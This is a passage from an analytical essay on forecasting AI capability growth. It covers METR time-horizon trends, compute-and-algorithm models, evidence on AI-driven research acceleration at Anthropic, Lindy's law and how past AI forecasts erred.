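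Part of that increase came from METR's new set of tasks, which had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about 5.3 hours, close to the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6. By May, the longest horizon on METR's chart was about 16 hours, about three times the adjusted ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also suggested that growth might be linear. The horizon rose by 45 minutes in the 16 weeks between o3 and GPT-5. At that pace, it would have reached about four hours by May 2026, a quarter of the measured value.

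The data took a little longer to contradict their model of base and reasoning ability, because it predicted rapid growth until the middle of the year. Extending GPT-5's horizon at METR's old rate gives a little over six hours in early June 2026, and the model projected growth close to that rate. By then both components had passed their inflection points, so each could at most double again, which put the model's ceiling at no more than about 25 hours. The ceiling was probably nearer half that, since base ability was 18 months past its inflection point.

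In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public AI models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The excess over 25 hours is too small to matter, but the growth rate is stronger evidence. Under the growth model, relative growth should have been falling since before June, yet the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the earlier estimates. Together these results refute a plateau by mid-2026.

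METR's original exponential trend also grew too slowly. The next table shows Opus 4.5's time horizon, 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised tasks, projected one year ahead at three growth rates.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 18 hours |
| 4.3 months | 37 hours |
| 3.6 months | 54 hours |

The measured 27 hours falls between the first two. Joining the old and new figures into one series gives a doubling time of about five months, but this is weak evidence that growth has slowed, because the new figures come from different tasks and changing the tasks can easily move a horizon by half. Growth rates are more reliable when every model attempts the same tasks.

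Cotra's forecasts show that choosing a rate was hard even for someone who knew the data well. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied, with a 60% chance of between about 15 and 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, she called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure is close to her first forecast, though both concerned the kind of task in METR's older set, which could no longer measure the best models.

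It is less certain whether growth sped up again in 2026, after the change that came with reasoning models. Marcus noted in May that Claude Mythos Preview, which had stood out on METR's chart, was close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

Evidence from inside one company points to a further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information about Anthropic's research and unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. According to the same article, the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion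 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate future growth, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on everyday work has grown slowly. That slow growth is a good reason not to apply the 3.6-month doubling time to all research work, but it isn't evidence of saturation on METR's tasks, where the November results show rapid growth.

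Those results are also consistent with a ceiling not far above the present level. Suppose horizons followed a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, and 27 hours were an eighth of the ceiling. The ceiling would be 216 hours, a little over five working weeks, and the inflection point would be about ten months away. The current doubling time would have lengthened only to 4.1 months. The Bayesian estimate of 4.3 months had a range of 3.7 to 5.1, so a difference of half a month would be hard to detect. If the damping function stayed flat until halfway to the ceiling, the doubling time would not have lengthened at all.

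## Can models of compute and research effort foresee an AI slowdown?

Models of compute and research effort can predict slower AI progress from a forecast of slower growth in computing power. The size of the predicted slowdown depends on how algorithms improve, and the available data do not settle that. In 2026, one leading developer's AI progress sped up without faster growth in its training compute, which the simplest of these models does not allow for.

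### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. From 2019 to 2025 time horizons grew exponentially, and so did compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers carry out to train models and test ideas. Their model explains the first trend by the second. It begins with

Y = F(AC)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A measures the quality of the algorithms, meaning all the methods for building and training a model. If A doubles, a developer can produce an equally able model with half the compute. The function F can have any smooth shape. If a 1% rise in AC raises the horizon by γ per cent, the relative growth rates obey

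Y'/Y = γ(C'/C + A'/A)

The next equation describes research on algorithms:

A'/A = aE^λ A^(-β)

Here E is the compute that developers use for experiments, and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up with more experiments, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues used an equation of the same form for semiconductors, with researchers in place of experiments.

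If experimental compute grows at a constant relative rate, algorithms settle into constant growth too. This requires A^β to rise as fast as E^λ, which gives

A'/A = (λ/β) × E'/E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress gets halfway to this steady rate within months. They then assume that experimental and training compute grow together, at a relative rate g, and reach their main result:

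Y'/Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g

If γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

With their constants, 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon's relative growth rate is 0.885 times that of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, its growth rate g is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, and the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, almost exactly METR's long-run figure of 207 days. If compute growth slows from two doublings a year to one, g halves and the horizon's doubling time rises to 13.6 months. Over three years, the horizon then grows about 6-fold instead of 40-fold.

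This model has no ceiling. Even if developers stopped adding compute, algorithms would keep improving under the equation for A, though more and more slowly. The model can therefore forecast when growth will slow, but not the level at which growth would stop.

### A seven-year delay

To apply the model, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's 2018–2025 compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI data. For later years they used OpenAI's spending projections through 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows.

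The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. It is longer because a model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings after compute slows to reach one month. In the worked example, each of those doublings takes 6.8 months longer than it would have without the slowdown. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it needs about 2.3 more doublings, which adds roughly 16 months to the delay.

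These dates rest on a 2025 spending plan for one company, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. Its strength is that the projected slowdown comes from planned spending rather than from the growth data. OpenAI's compute growth had not slowed when they wrote, and fitting a curve to time horizons could not have predicted a slowdown in 2028.

### Separating compute from algorithms

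The equations hold only if γ stays constant as compute increases. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods, so comparing them varies C while holding A fixed. A history of the best models can't separate the two effects, because compute and algorithms improved together.

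On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude. After each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation. Correcting for models that used their compute inefficiently raised this to 95%. But the lines flattened somewhat at the highest compute, the data covered only two model families, and the Qwen horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

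The flattening greatly affects the forecast. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the fit improved slightly, to 97%, but the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven. The data barely distinguish the two versions, so the shape of F poses the same problem as the shape of the damping function in an S-curve.

The evidence for the link from compute to algorithmic progress is weaker. Both compute and algorithms improved steadily between 2019 and 2025, so many different relationships between them would have produced the same time series. Whitfill and colleagues infer that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year on average. If algorithms improved at that rate regardless of compute, the past would look almost identical, but a compute slowdown would slow AI progress much less.

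| What drives algorithmic progress | Doubling time if compute grows fourfold a year | Doubling time if it grows twofold | Growth of the horizon in three years at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | 6.8 months | 13.6 months | 6-fold |
| Something unrelated to compute | 6.9 months | 9.4 months | 14-fold |

The 3.5-fold figure is itself very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

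Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both experiments and researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This small difference assumes a human workforce. With the same constants, research labour growing about 6.7-fold a year would cancel the whole effect of compute growth falling from fourfold to twofold. No company can hire that fast for long, but AI systems that do research might add labour at that rate.

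The main model applies only if there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute.

### Faster progress without faster compute

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's records of compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The earlier estimate that progress had roughly doubled was a judgement based on all this evidence. The benchmark scores alone gave a similar result. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

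METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused this. If a point on the index represents a fixed percentage rise in the time horizon, the result conflicts with the equation in which horizon growth is a constant multiple of compute growth. With the constants from the worked example, the equation could still hold only if experimental compute had grown about 50-fold a year instead of fourfold, so something else probably changed.

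Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the progress in recent years to algorithms. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. He compares models by their loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A lower loss means the model predicts text better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index.

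| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, yet o1 and o3 scored higher because of reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks correctly. The table shows that a forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have missed most of the gain. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the table is not evidence that ability rose without additional compute.

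Kaplan's account is also compatible with half of the Whitfill model, because he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If developers use most of their compute to find better algorithms, the final training runs can stay small while total compute remains essential. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues put training at only a tenth of total compute. With that split, a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress much more than a cap on the size of training runs, which would have little effect.

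*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, also forecast a slowdown. It estimated that time horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, up from roughly 3-fold before 2024, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Like Hubbert's, this reasoning compares growth with the room left. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's compute and that share grows tenfold a year, it reaches the whole budget in two years and can then grow only as fast as the budget.

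This slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The latest doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues, 3.6 months, still means 10-fold growth a year. The forecast has another year to run, but AI's own contribution to research may already have been making up for the one limiting factor in the forecast.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Employees said that AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely contributed on its own. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

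Anthropic's redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi, so outsiders have to trust METR on this finding. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His reason is understandable, but the redactions leave the public without the measurements that an input-based forecast needs.

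The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already built a model in which AI does part of the research. Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments a developer can run, and neither can fully replace the other. The model multiplies that number by research taste, the skill of choosing the most informative experiments. As AI improves, it supplies more of the coding labour and better taste, which speeds up the next improvement. Diminishing returns counteract this speedup, because each gain in efficiency takes more research than the last.

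A simplified equation shows how the two forces compete. Let X be the research inputs that come from outside the loop, such as chips and people, and suppose that AI multiplies their effect by A^φ. Then

A'/A = aXA^(φ-β)

If φ is greater than β, AI improves as a researcher faster than the problems get harder. Progress then accelerates like von Foerster's population curve, even if the numbers of chips and staff stay constant, until something else runs short. If φ is smaller than β, progress slows whenever X stops growing.

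When X keeps growing and φ is smaller than β, the loop still speeds up progress, but only to a new steady rate, equal to the growth rate of X divided by β - φ instead of by β. With the constants from the worked example, a φ of about 0.65β would be enough to raise the overall pace 1.9-fold. METR's result therefore fits both a one-time step up to a faster exponential, after which a compute slowdown would still slow progress, and the early part of a runaway acceleration. The growth data up to October 2026 are not enough to tell which is happening.

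METR's report surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. Their main milestone is an AI researcher so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Before the update, the team member who expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

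Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates in several ways. They kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and the median date among these was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates were later. They also extended recent trends in research taste, the share of work that AI does, and self-reported productivity, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

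Filtering the simulations this way makes sense if the equations are right and only the constants are uncertain. But when a model assigns a probability of under 4% to what then happens, its equations may be wrong, and we can't tell whether they are from the few simulated histories that pass the filter. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. The other methods extend trends from short records, so they have the usual weakness of such forecasts.

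### The case against AI-driven acceleration

Sceptics can accept that benchmark scores at Anthropic rose faster and still doubt that AI research was the main reason. Their best argument is that researchers' output would have had to grow a great deal. In the version of the Whitfill model that includes labour, with λ set to 1, doubling every researcher's output speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.6. Algorithms account for roughly half of all progress in the model, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.3. For an overall speed-up of 1.7, researchers would have to produce nearly four times as much.

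Direct evidence for a gain of that size is thin:

- Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the code figures that researchers' total output had more than doubled. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.
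- In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew how unreliable such answers are.

METR's staff had good reason for caution. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a randomised trial from 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The trial shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect, though it doesn't indicate how much AI helps now, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026.

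Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also finds a fourfold gain hard to believe, and suggests settling the question by surveying employees who have thought carefully about it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August and plays some part in over 90%. If the work Claude leads took no human time and everything else continued at its old speed, output would rise by only about 35%. Most of any larger gain would have to come from tasks that people still lead.

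Other causes could explain the gap. METR warns that it may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to advances that did not depend on AI, or to reasons why Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually low. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks. In OpenAI's data on everyday research work, horizons at 80% success grew slowly, which supports this concern.

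Sceptics can also point to semiconductors, where steady progress required ever more researchers. AI may now provide a large new supply of research labour, but if φ is below β, progress will speed up only until it reaches some faster pace, and will then depend on chips again.

The strongest reply is that METR had seen the confidential data and, according to thezvi, had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. The sceptics' case does not refute the faster benchmark progress, since even the low end of METR's interval is 1.5. Their case is stronger against the claim that AI caused 80% of the speed-up, and strongest against forecasts that assume the loop will keep strengthening.

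### Power, chips, data and money

Physical inputs are easier to count than research ideas. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could become if compute kept growing about fourfold a year. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. The supply of training data was far less certain, and estimates of the largest run it would allow varied by a factor of more than 3,000.

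If training compute grew fourfold a year towards the endpoint of 2 × 10^29 operations, it would reach about 8 × 10^26 in 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used less than an eighth of this amount, or about 10^26 operations. Their developers had found ways to make progress with less compute, so the limits that Sevilla and colleagues calculated have not yet been tested. From 10^26 operations, training compute could double about 11 times before reaching the endpoint.

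The power supply for AI data centres has grown at least as fast as the study projected. The study projected that a single site might draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI estimated that by September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre already had about 0.95 gigawatts for its computing equipment.

Growth in chip supply has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. This means the exponential growth rate fell by about half. Applied directly to these figures, the Whitfill model would have predicted that the horizon's doubling time would double, but measured doubling times got shorter.

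That comparison is an imperfect test. Chips sold earlier remain in use, so growth in installed computing power slows later than growth in sales. A leading developer can also grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips, and new chips may take a year or more to affect a released model. But no developer's share can exceed 100%, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in any one developer's compute must eventually slow to about that rate. At that rate, the worked example gives a doubling time of about 10 months.

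Money limits how many chips and power stations developers can order. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd asks whether the company can keep to its longer-term trend of tenfold a year once it can no longer take customers from OpenAI. Spending compounds too, so a developer that spends $20 billion a year on compute and increases this 2.5-fold every year would need about $780 billion a year after four years. Unless investors saw very large revenues by then, spending growth would slow before chips or electricity ran out.

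Data may be the least useful input for forecasting. Reinforcement learning uses tasks and automatic checks that developers can create, so the stock of existing text no longer sets a clear limit on training. METR saw no sign that data would become a serious constraint within a year, but that judgement rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### What these models still lack

AI forecasters have the first of the five things that a model needs to show a limit in advance for compute. They can also independently estimate how much compute will be available a few years ahead, because factories, power connections and spending plans take years to turn into working chips. Whitfill and colleagues could therefore predict a slowdown in 2028 while compute was still growing at its old rate. The estimate can change when companies revise their plans, but forecasters don't derive it from the curve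 they want to forecast.

A bacterium's yield per gram of sugar is nearly constant, but better algorithms have increased the ability a developer gets from each operation severalfold a year, and nobody knows how far that ability can rise. Because better algorithms can substitute for compute, we cannot calculate a ceiling on ability from the largest feasible training run alone.

The weakest part of these models is the law that links inputs to progress. Estimates of the effect of training compute rest mainly on two families of older AI models, and the values of β and φ, which determine whether AI research accelerates or fades, are almost unconstrained. It is also unclear which factor would run short first. A forecaster in 2024 might have named electricity, Whitfill and colleagues chose compute spending, and researchers with access to Anthropic's records changed their minds about the bottlenecks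 several times in 11 weeks.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular disclosure of how much research AI performs and how developers divide their compute. These figures would help forecasters by giving them a variable for AI's share of the work, but if that share grows along with the other inputs, the data still would not separate its effect from theirs. To separate them, developers would have to vary one input on purpose. For example, they could give some research teams half the usual experimental compute for a few months and measure how much less progress those teams make. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments of this kind in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

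## How far ahead can a trend be trusted when the ceiling is unknown?

If a forecaster can't determine the ceiling from either the growth record or a model of the inputs, they can usually still trust a trend for about one more doubling. Beyond two or three doublings, the forecast depends mostly on what they assume about the ceiling.

### When matched curves separate

Suppose an exponential curve and three logistic curves have the same size and relative growth rate today. The table gives their later sizes, and the ceilings of the logistic curves, as multiples of today's size.

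| Current doubling times from now | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 8 | Logistic, ceiling 32 | Logistic, ceiling 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 64 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 43.8 |

After one doubling time, even the lowest ceiling makes a difference of only 4%. After three, the exponential is 65% above the curve with that ceiling, and after six it is more than eight times as high. In the worst case, growth stops today without warning, and the exponential is too high by a factor of two after one doubling time and 64 after six.

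How many years a forecast stays useful therefore depends on how fast the quantity doubles. Pearl and Reed's population curve stayed accurate for 20 years partly because the US population grew by only about a quarter between 1920 and 1940. AI time horizons recently doubled every 3.6 months, which is more than three doublings a year. From a starting point of 27 hours, the exponential reaches about 270 hours after one year, while a logistic curve with a ceiling eight times today's level reaches 144. After two years, the exponential reaches about 2,700 hours and the logistic about 210.

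Forecasts also get worse with distance when a trend never bends. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models a technology as improving by a fixed average percentage plus a random shock each year. Future shocks accumulate, and the forecaster can only estimate the average from past data. If the shocks are independent with variance K² and the record covers m years, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead, on a logarithmic scale, is

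K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate. It equals the contribution of future shocks when the forecast horizon, τ, is as long as the past record, m.

### Lindy's law

Lindy's law predicts how long something will last from its age alone. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers told at Lindy's, a delicatessen (Ord 2023, *The Lindy Effect*). In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed it as the default for anyone who treats AI progress as a complete mystery. He counted the current trend from 2019, making it seven years old, and gave it a 22% chance of ending within the next two years.

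To derive this figure, assume that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. If a is the trend's age and T its total duration, a/T is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if a/T is no more than a/(a + t), so the probability of that is

a/(a + t)

With a = 7 and t = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of an earlier end is 22%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive the same formula from a different assumption, that a break occurs at a constant but unknown rate. Each year without a break makes a high rate less plausible.

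Alexander describes the seven further years as both an average and a median, but only the median is right, because the mean is infinite under this distribution. The years from age 7 to age 14 add about 4.9 years to the expected future duration. The years from 14 to 28 add another 4.9, because the period is twice as long and the chance of surviving to each corresponding point is half as large. Every further doubling of age adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

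Ord shows that a rule in which the mean remaining lifetime equals the current age needs a different distribution, in which a trend of age a has a probability of (a/(a + t))² of surviving another t years. A seven-year-old trend would then have a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining lifetime would be only 2.9 years.

### When the trend began

The result also depends heavily on the start date. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander lists landmarks in the development of language models, several of which could serve as the start.

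| Start of the count | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017, the transformer, the network design behind language models | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2022, chatbots | 4 years | 33% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 20 months | 55% |

Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours a late start because growth in time horizons sped up in 2024. But the next change could be another acceleration, so 55% is not the probability of a slowdown.

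*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends averaging over several plausible start dates, which gives 28% for the five in the table. It adds that a forecaster can shift weight towards the dates whose predictions prove better, but this happens slowly. If someone gave equal weight to 2019 and September 2024 and then saw six more months without a break, the weight on September 2024 would fall only from 50% to 45%.

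The same article warns that such rules usually overstate the chance of an unprecedented event because they ignore what people knew at the start. It suggests adding imaginary years of observation to represent that knowledge. Adding three years lowers the 55% to 30%, but the result then depends heavily on the forecaster's judgement.

### Why age alone predicts little

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott has applied the same formula to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species. Caves (2000) objects in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that it cannot work universally. If someone knows that a timer runs for 30 minutes and sees that 20 have passed, the formula gives an even chance of at least 20 more minutes, although only 10 remain.

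The mistake is to use a fact about a whole group to predict the future of one member whose age is known. Half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give an old dog an even chance of doubling its age. In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. Caves reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

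Gott's formula has a good record on groups. Ord reports that Gott applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on one day in 1993, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% ranges. This does not answer Caves, because Gott selected the plays without regard to age. The ranges were also very wide. For a seven-year-old trend, the formula gives a 95% range of about two months to 273 years of remaining life.

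Caves accepts the formula only when no typical time scale can be identified. AI has several such time scales. Developers' spending plans run to 2030, data centres take years to build, and the landmarks since 2010 came two to seven years apart. So his objection is a good reason not to use 22% as a forecast. Alexander also prefers to model the process where possible. He uses the rule mainly to challenge people who claim to know nothing about AI's dynamics yet expect progress to stop soon. That challenge is weaker if the count starts in 2024.

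### From duration to size

A forecaster could apply Lindy's law to size instead of time. The median ceiling would then be twice the current level, which is also where early S-curve fits tend to put it. But the two versions give very different forecasts for anything that grows exponentially. Under the time version, seven more years at one doubling every 4.3 months would bring about 20 doublings of the AI time horizon, while the median under the size version is one doubling.

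Sandberg and colleagues point out that growth is unlikely to be near halfway at any given moment, because an S-curve passes through its middle quickly. A logistic curve takes about 20 of its initial doubling times to rise from 0.1% to 99.9% of its ceiling, but only about three of those to rise from 25% to 75%. A random moment in the full rise therefore has about a 16% chance of falling in that middle range, compared with 50% under the size version of the law.

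### Treating a fitted ceiling as a minimum

Early fits often put the ceiling near twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating any ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound. This advice would have helped readers of Pearl and Reed's population curve and Ge and colleagues' S-curve for AI time horizons, which both put the ceiling too low.

The advice fails if growth ends abruptly. For example, if growth stays exponential up to 90% of the true ceiling, then when the quantity is at 80% of that ceiling, a fitted ceiling of twice the current level is 60% too high.

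It can also fail when the data are very accurate, because the bias towards twice the current level comes largely from noise. If the true ceiling is 1,000, the initial growth rate is known, and the growth rate at a size of 50 is measured exactly, the logistic assumption extends the observed slowdown in a straight line.

| Damping function | Slowdown at a size of 50 | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
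| Slowdown starts late: H = 1 - (y/L)² | 0.25% | 20,000 |
| Logistic: H = 1 - y/L | 5% | 1,000 |
| Slowdown starts early: H = 1 - (y/L)^(1/2) | 22% | 224 |

With accurate data, the fitted ceiling is therefore a lower bound if the slowdown starts early and an upper bound if it starts late. Sandberg and colleagues expect the opposite, with a lower bound when damping grows linearly or faster with size and an upper bound when damping sets in quickly at small sizes. These examples suggest that their condition doesn't hold for accurate data.

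If the fitted ceiling keeps rising as the curve is refitted to new data, it is probably still too low, and if it keeps falling, it may be too high. But this check can mislead, as it did for the US population, whose fitted ceiling fell between 1920 and 1940 although it was already too low.

### Averaging over several curves

A forecaster who cannot choose between curves can combine them. In Bayesian model averaging, each curve starts with a prior weight. The forecaster multiplies this weight by the probability that the curve gives to the data, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. For an exponential and a logistic curve, the ratio of the final weights is

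(prior weight of exponential / prior weight of logistic) × (probability of data under exponential / probability of data under logistic)

If both curves fit equally well, the second fraction is 1 and the data don't change the weight on either curve. In the earlier example of 12 monthly readings that ended at an eighth of the ceiling, removing the ceiling lowered the log-likelihood by about 0.1, so the data are about 0.9 times as probable under the exponential as under the logistic. Someone who began with equal weights would end with 52% on the logistic, and someone who began with 90% on the exponential would still have 89% on it.

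This shortcut uses the best-fitting constants for each curve. A full calculation averages over all plausible values of the constants. This penalises needless flexibility but makes the answer depend on the priors for those constants.

The same thing happens in the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, where four curves predicted held-out results about equally well. Weighting them equally would imply a roughly 25% chance that time horizons never reach one month, because one of the four, the saturating curve, almost never gets there. That 25% would come almost entirely from the choice of equal weights.

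Averaging forecasts can also hide how much they differ. Six doubling times ahead, the exponential in the first table reaches 64 and the lowest logistic curve reaches 7.5. Their mean is about 36, which neither curve predicts, so reporting each outcome with its probability is more useful.

Sometimes a forecast comes entirely from the prior. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, assumed that the computation needed to discover algorithms as good as the human brain's was equally likely to be of any order of magnitude between the total used so far and 10^45 operations. If developers had used 10^30 operations and the total grew a thousandfold by 2030, they would cover 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of discovering such algorithms by then. With an upper limit of 10^40, the same reasoning gives 30%. Erdil halved his 20% to allow for errors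 in the model, though he thought the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 was higher than 10%.

### Which way recent AI forecasts erred

Past errors could in principle help a forecaster choose the weights. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a recurring survey. Its participants include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*).

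| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

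Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by this point. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

He attributes his early errors partly to a choice between two trends. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the faster and slower trends. This informal average was too low because the faster trend continued. Averaging limits the error when either trend might hold, but it will usually miss whichever one does.

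Todd's scoring is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. Other selections give different results:

- Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks they were 60% and 72.6%. Only the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was clearly too low, by 20 percentage points.
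- AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, four had failed because the predicted advance did not arrive by the deadline, such as AI making radiologists obsolete.

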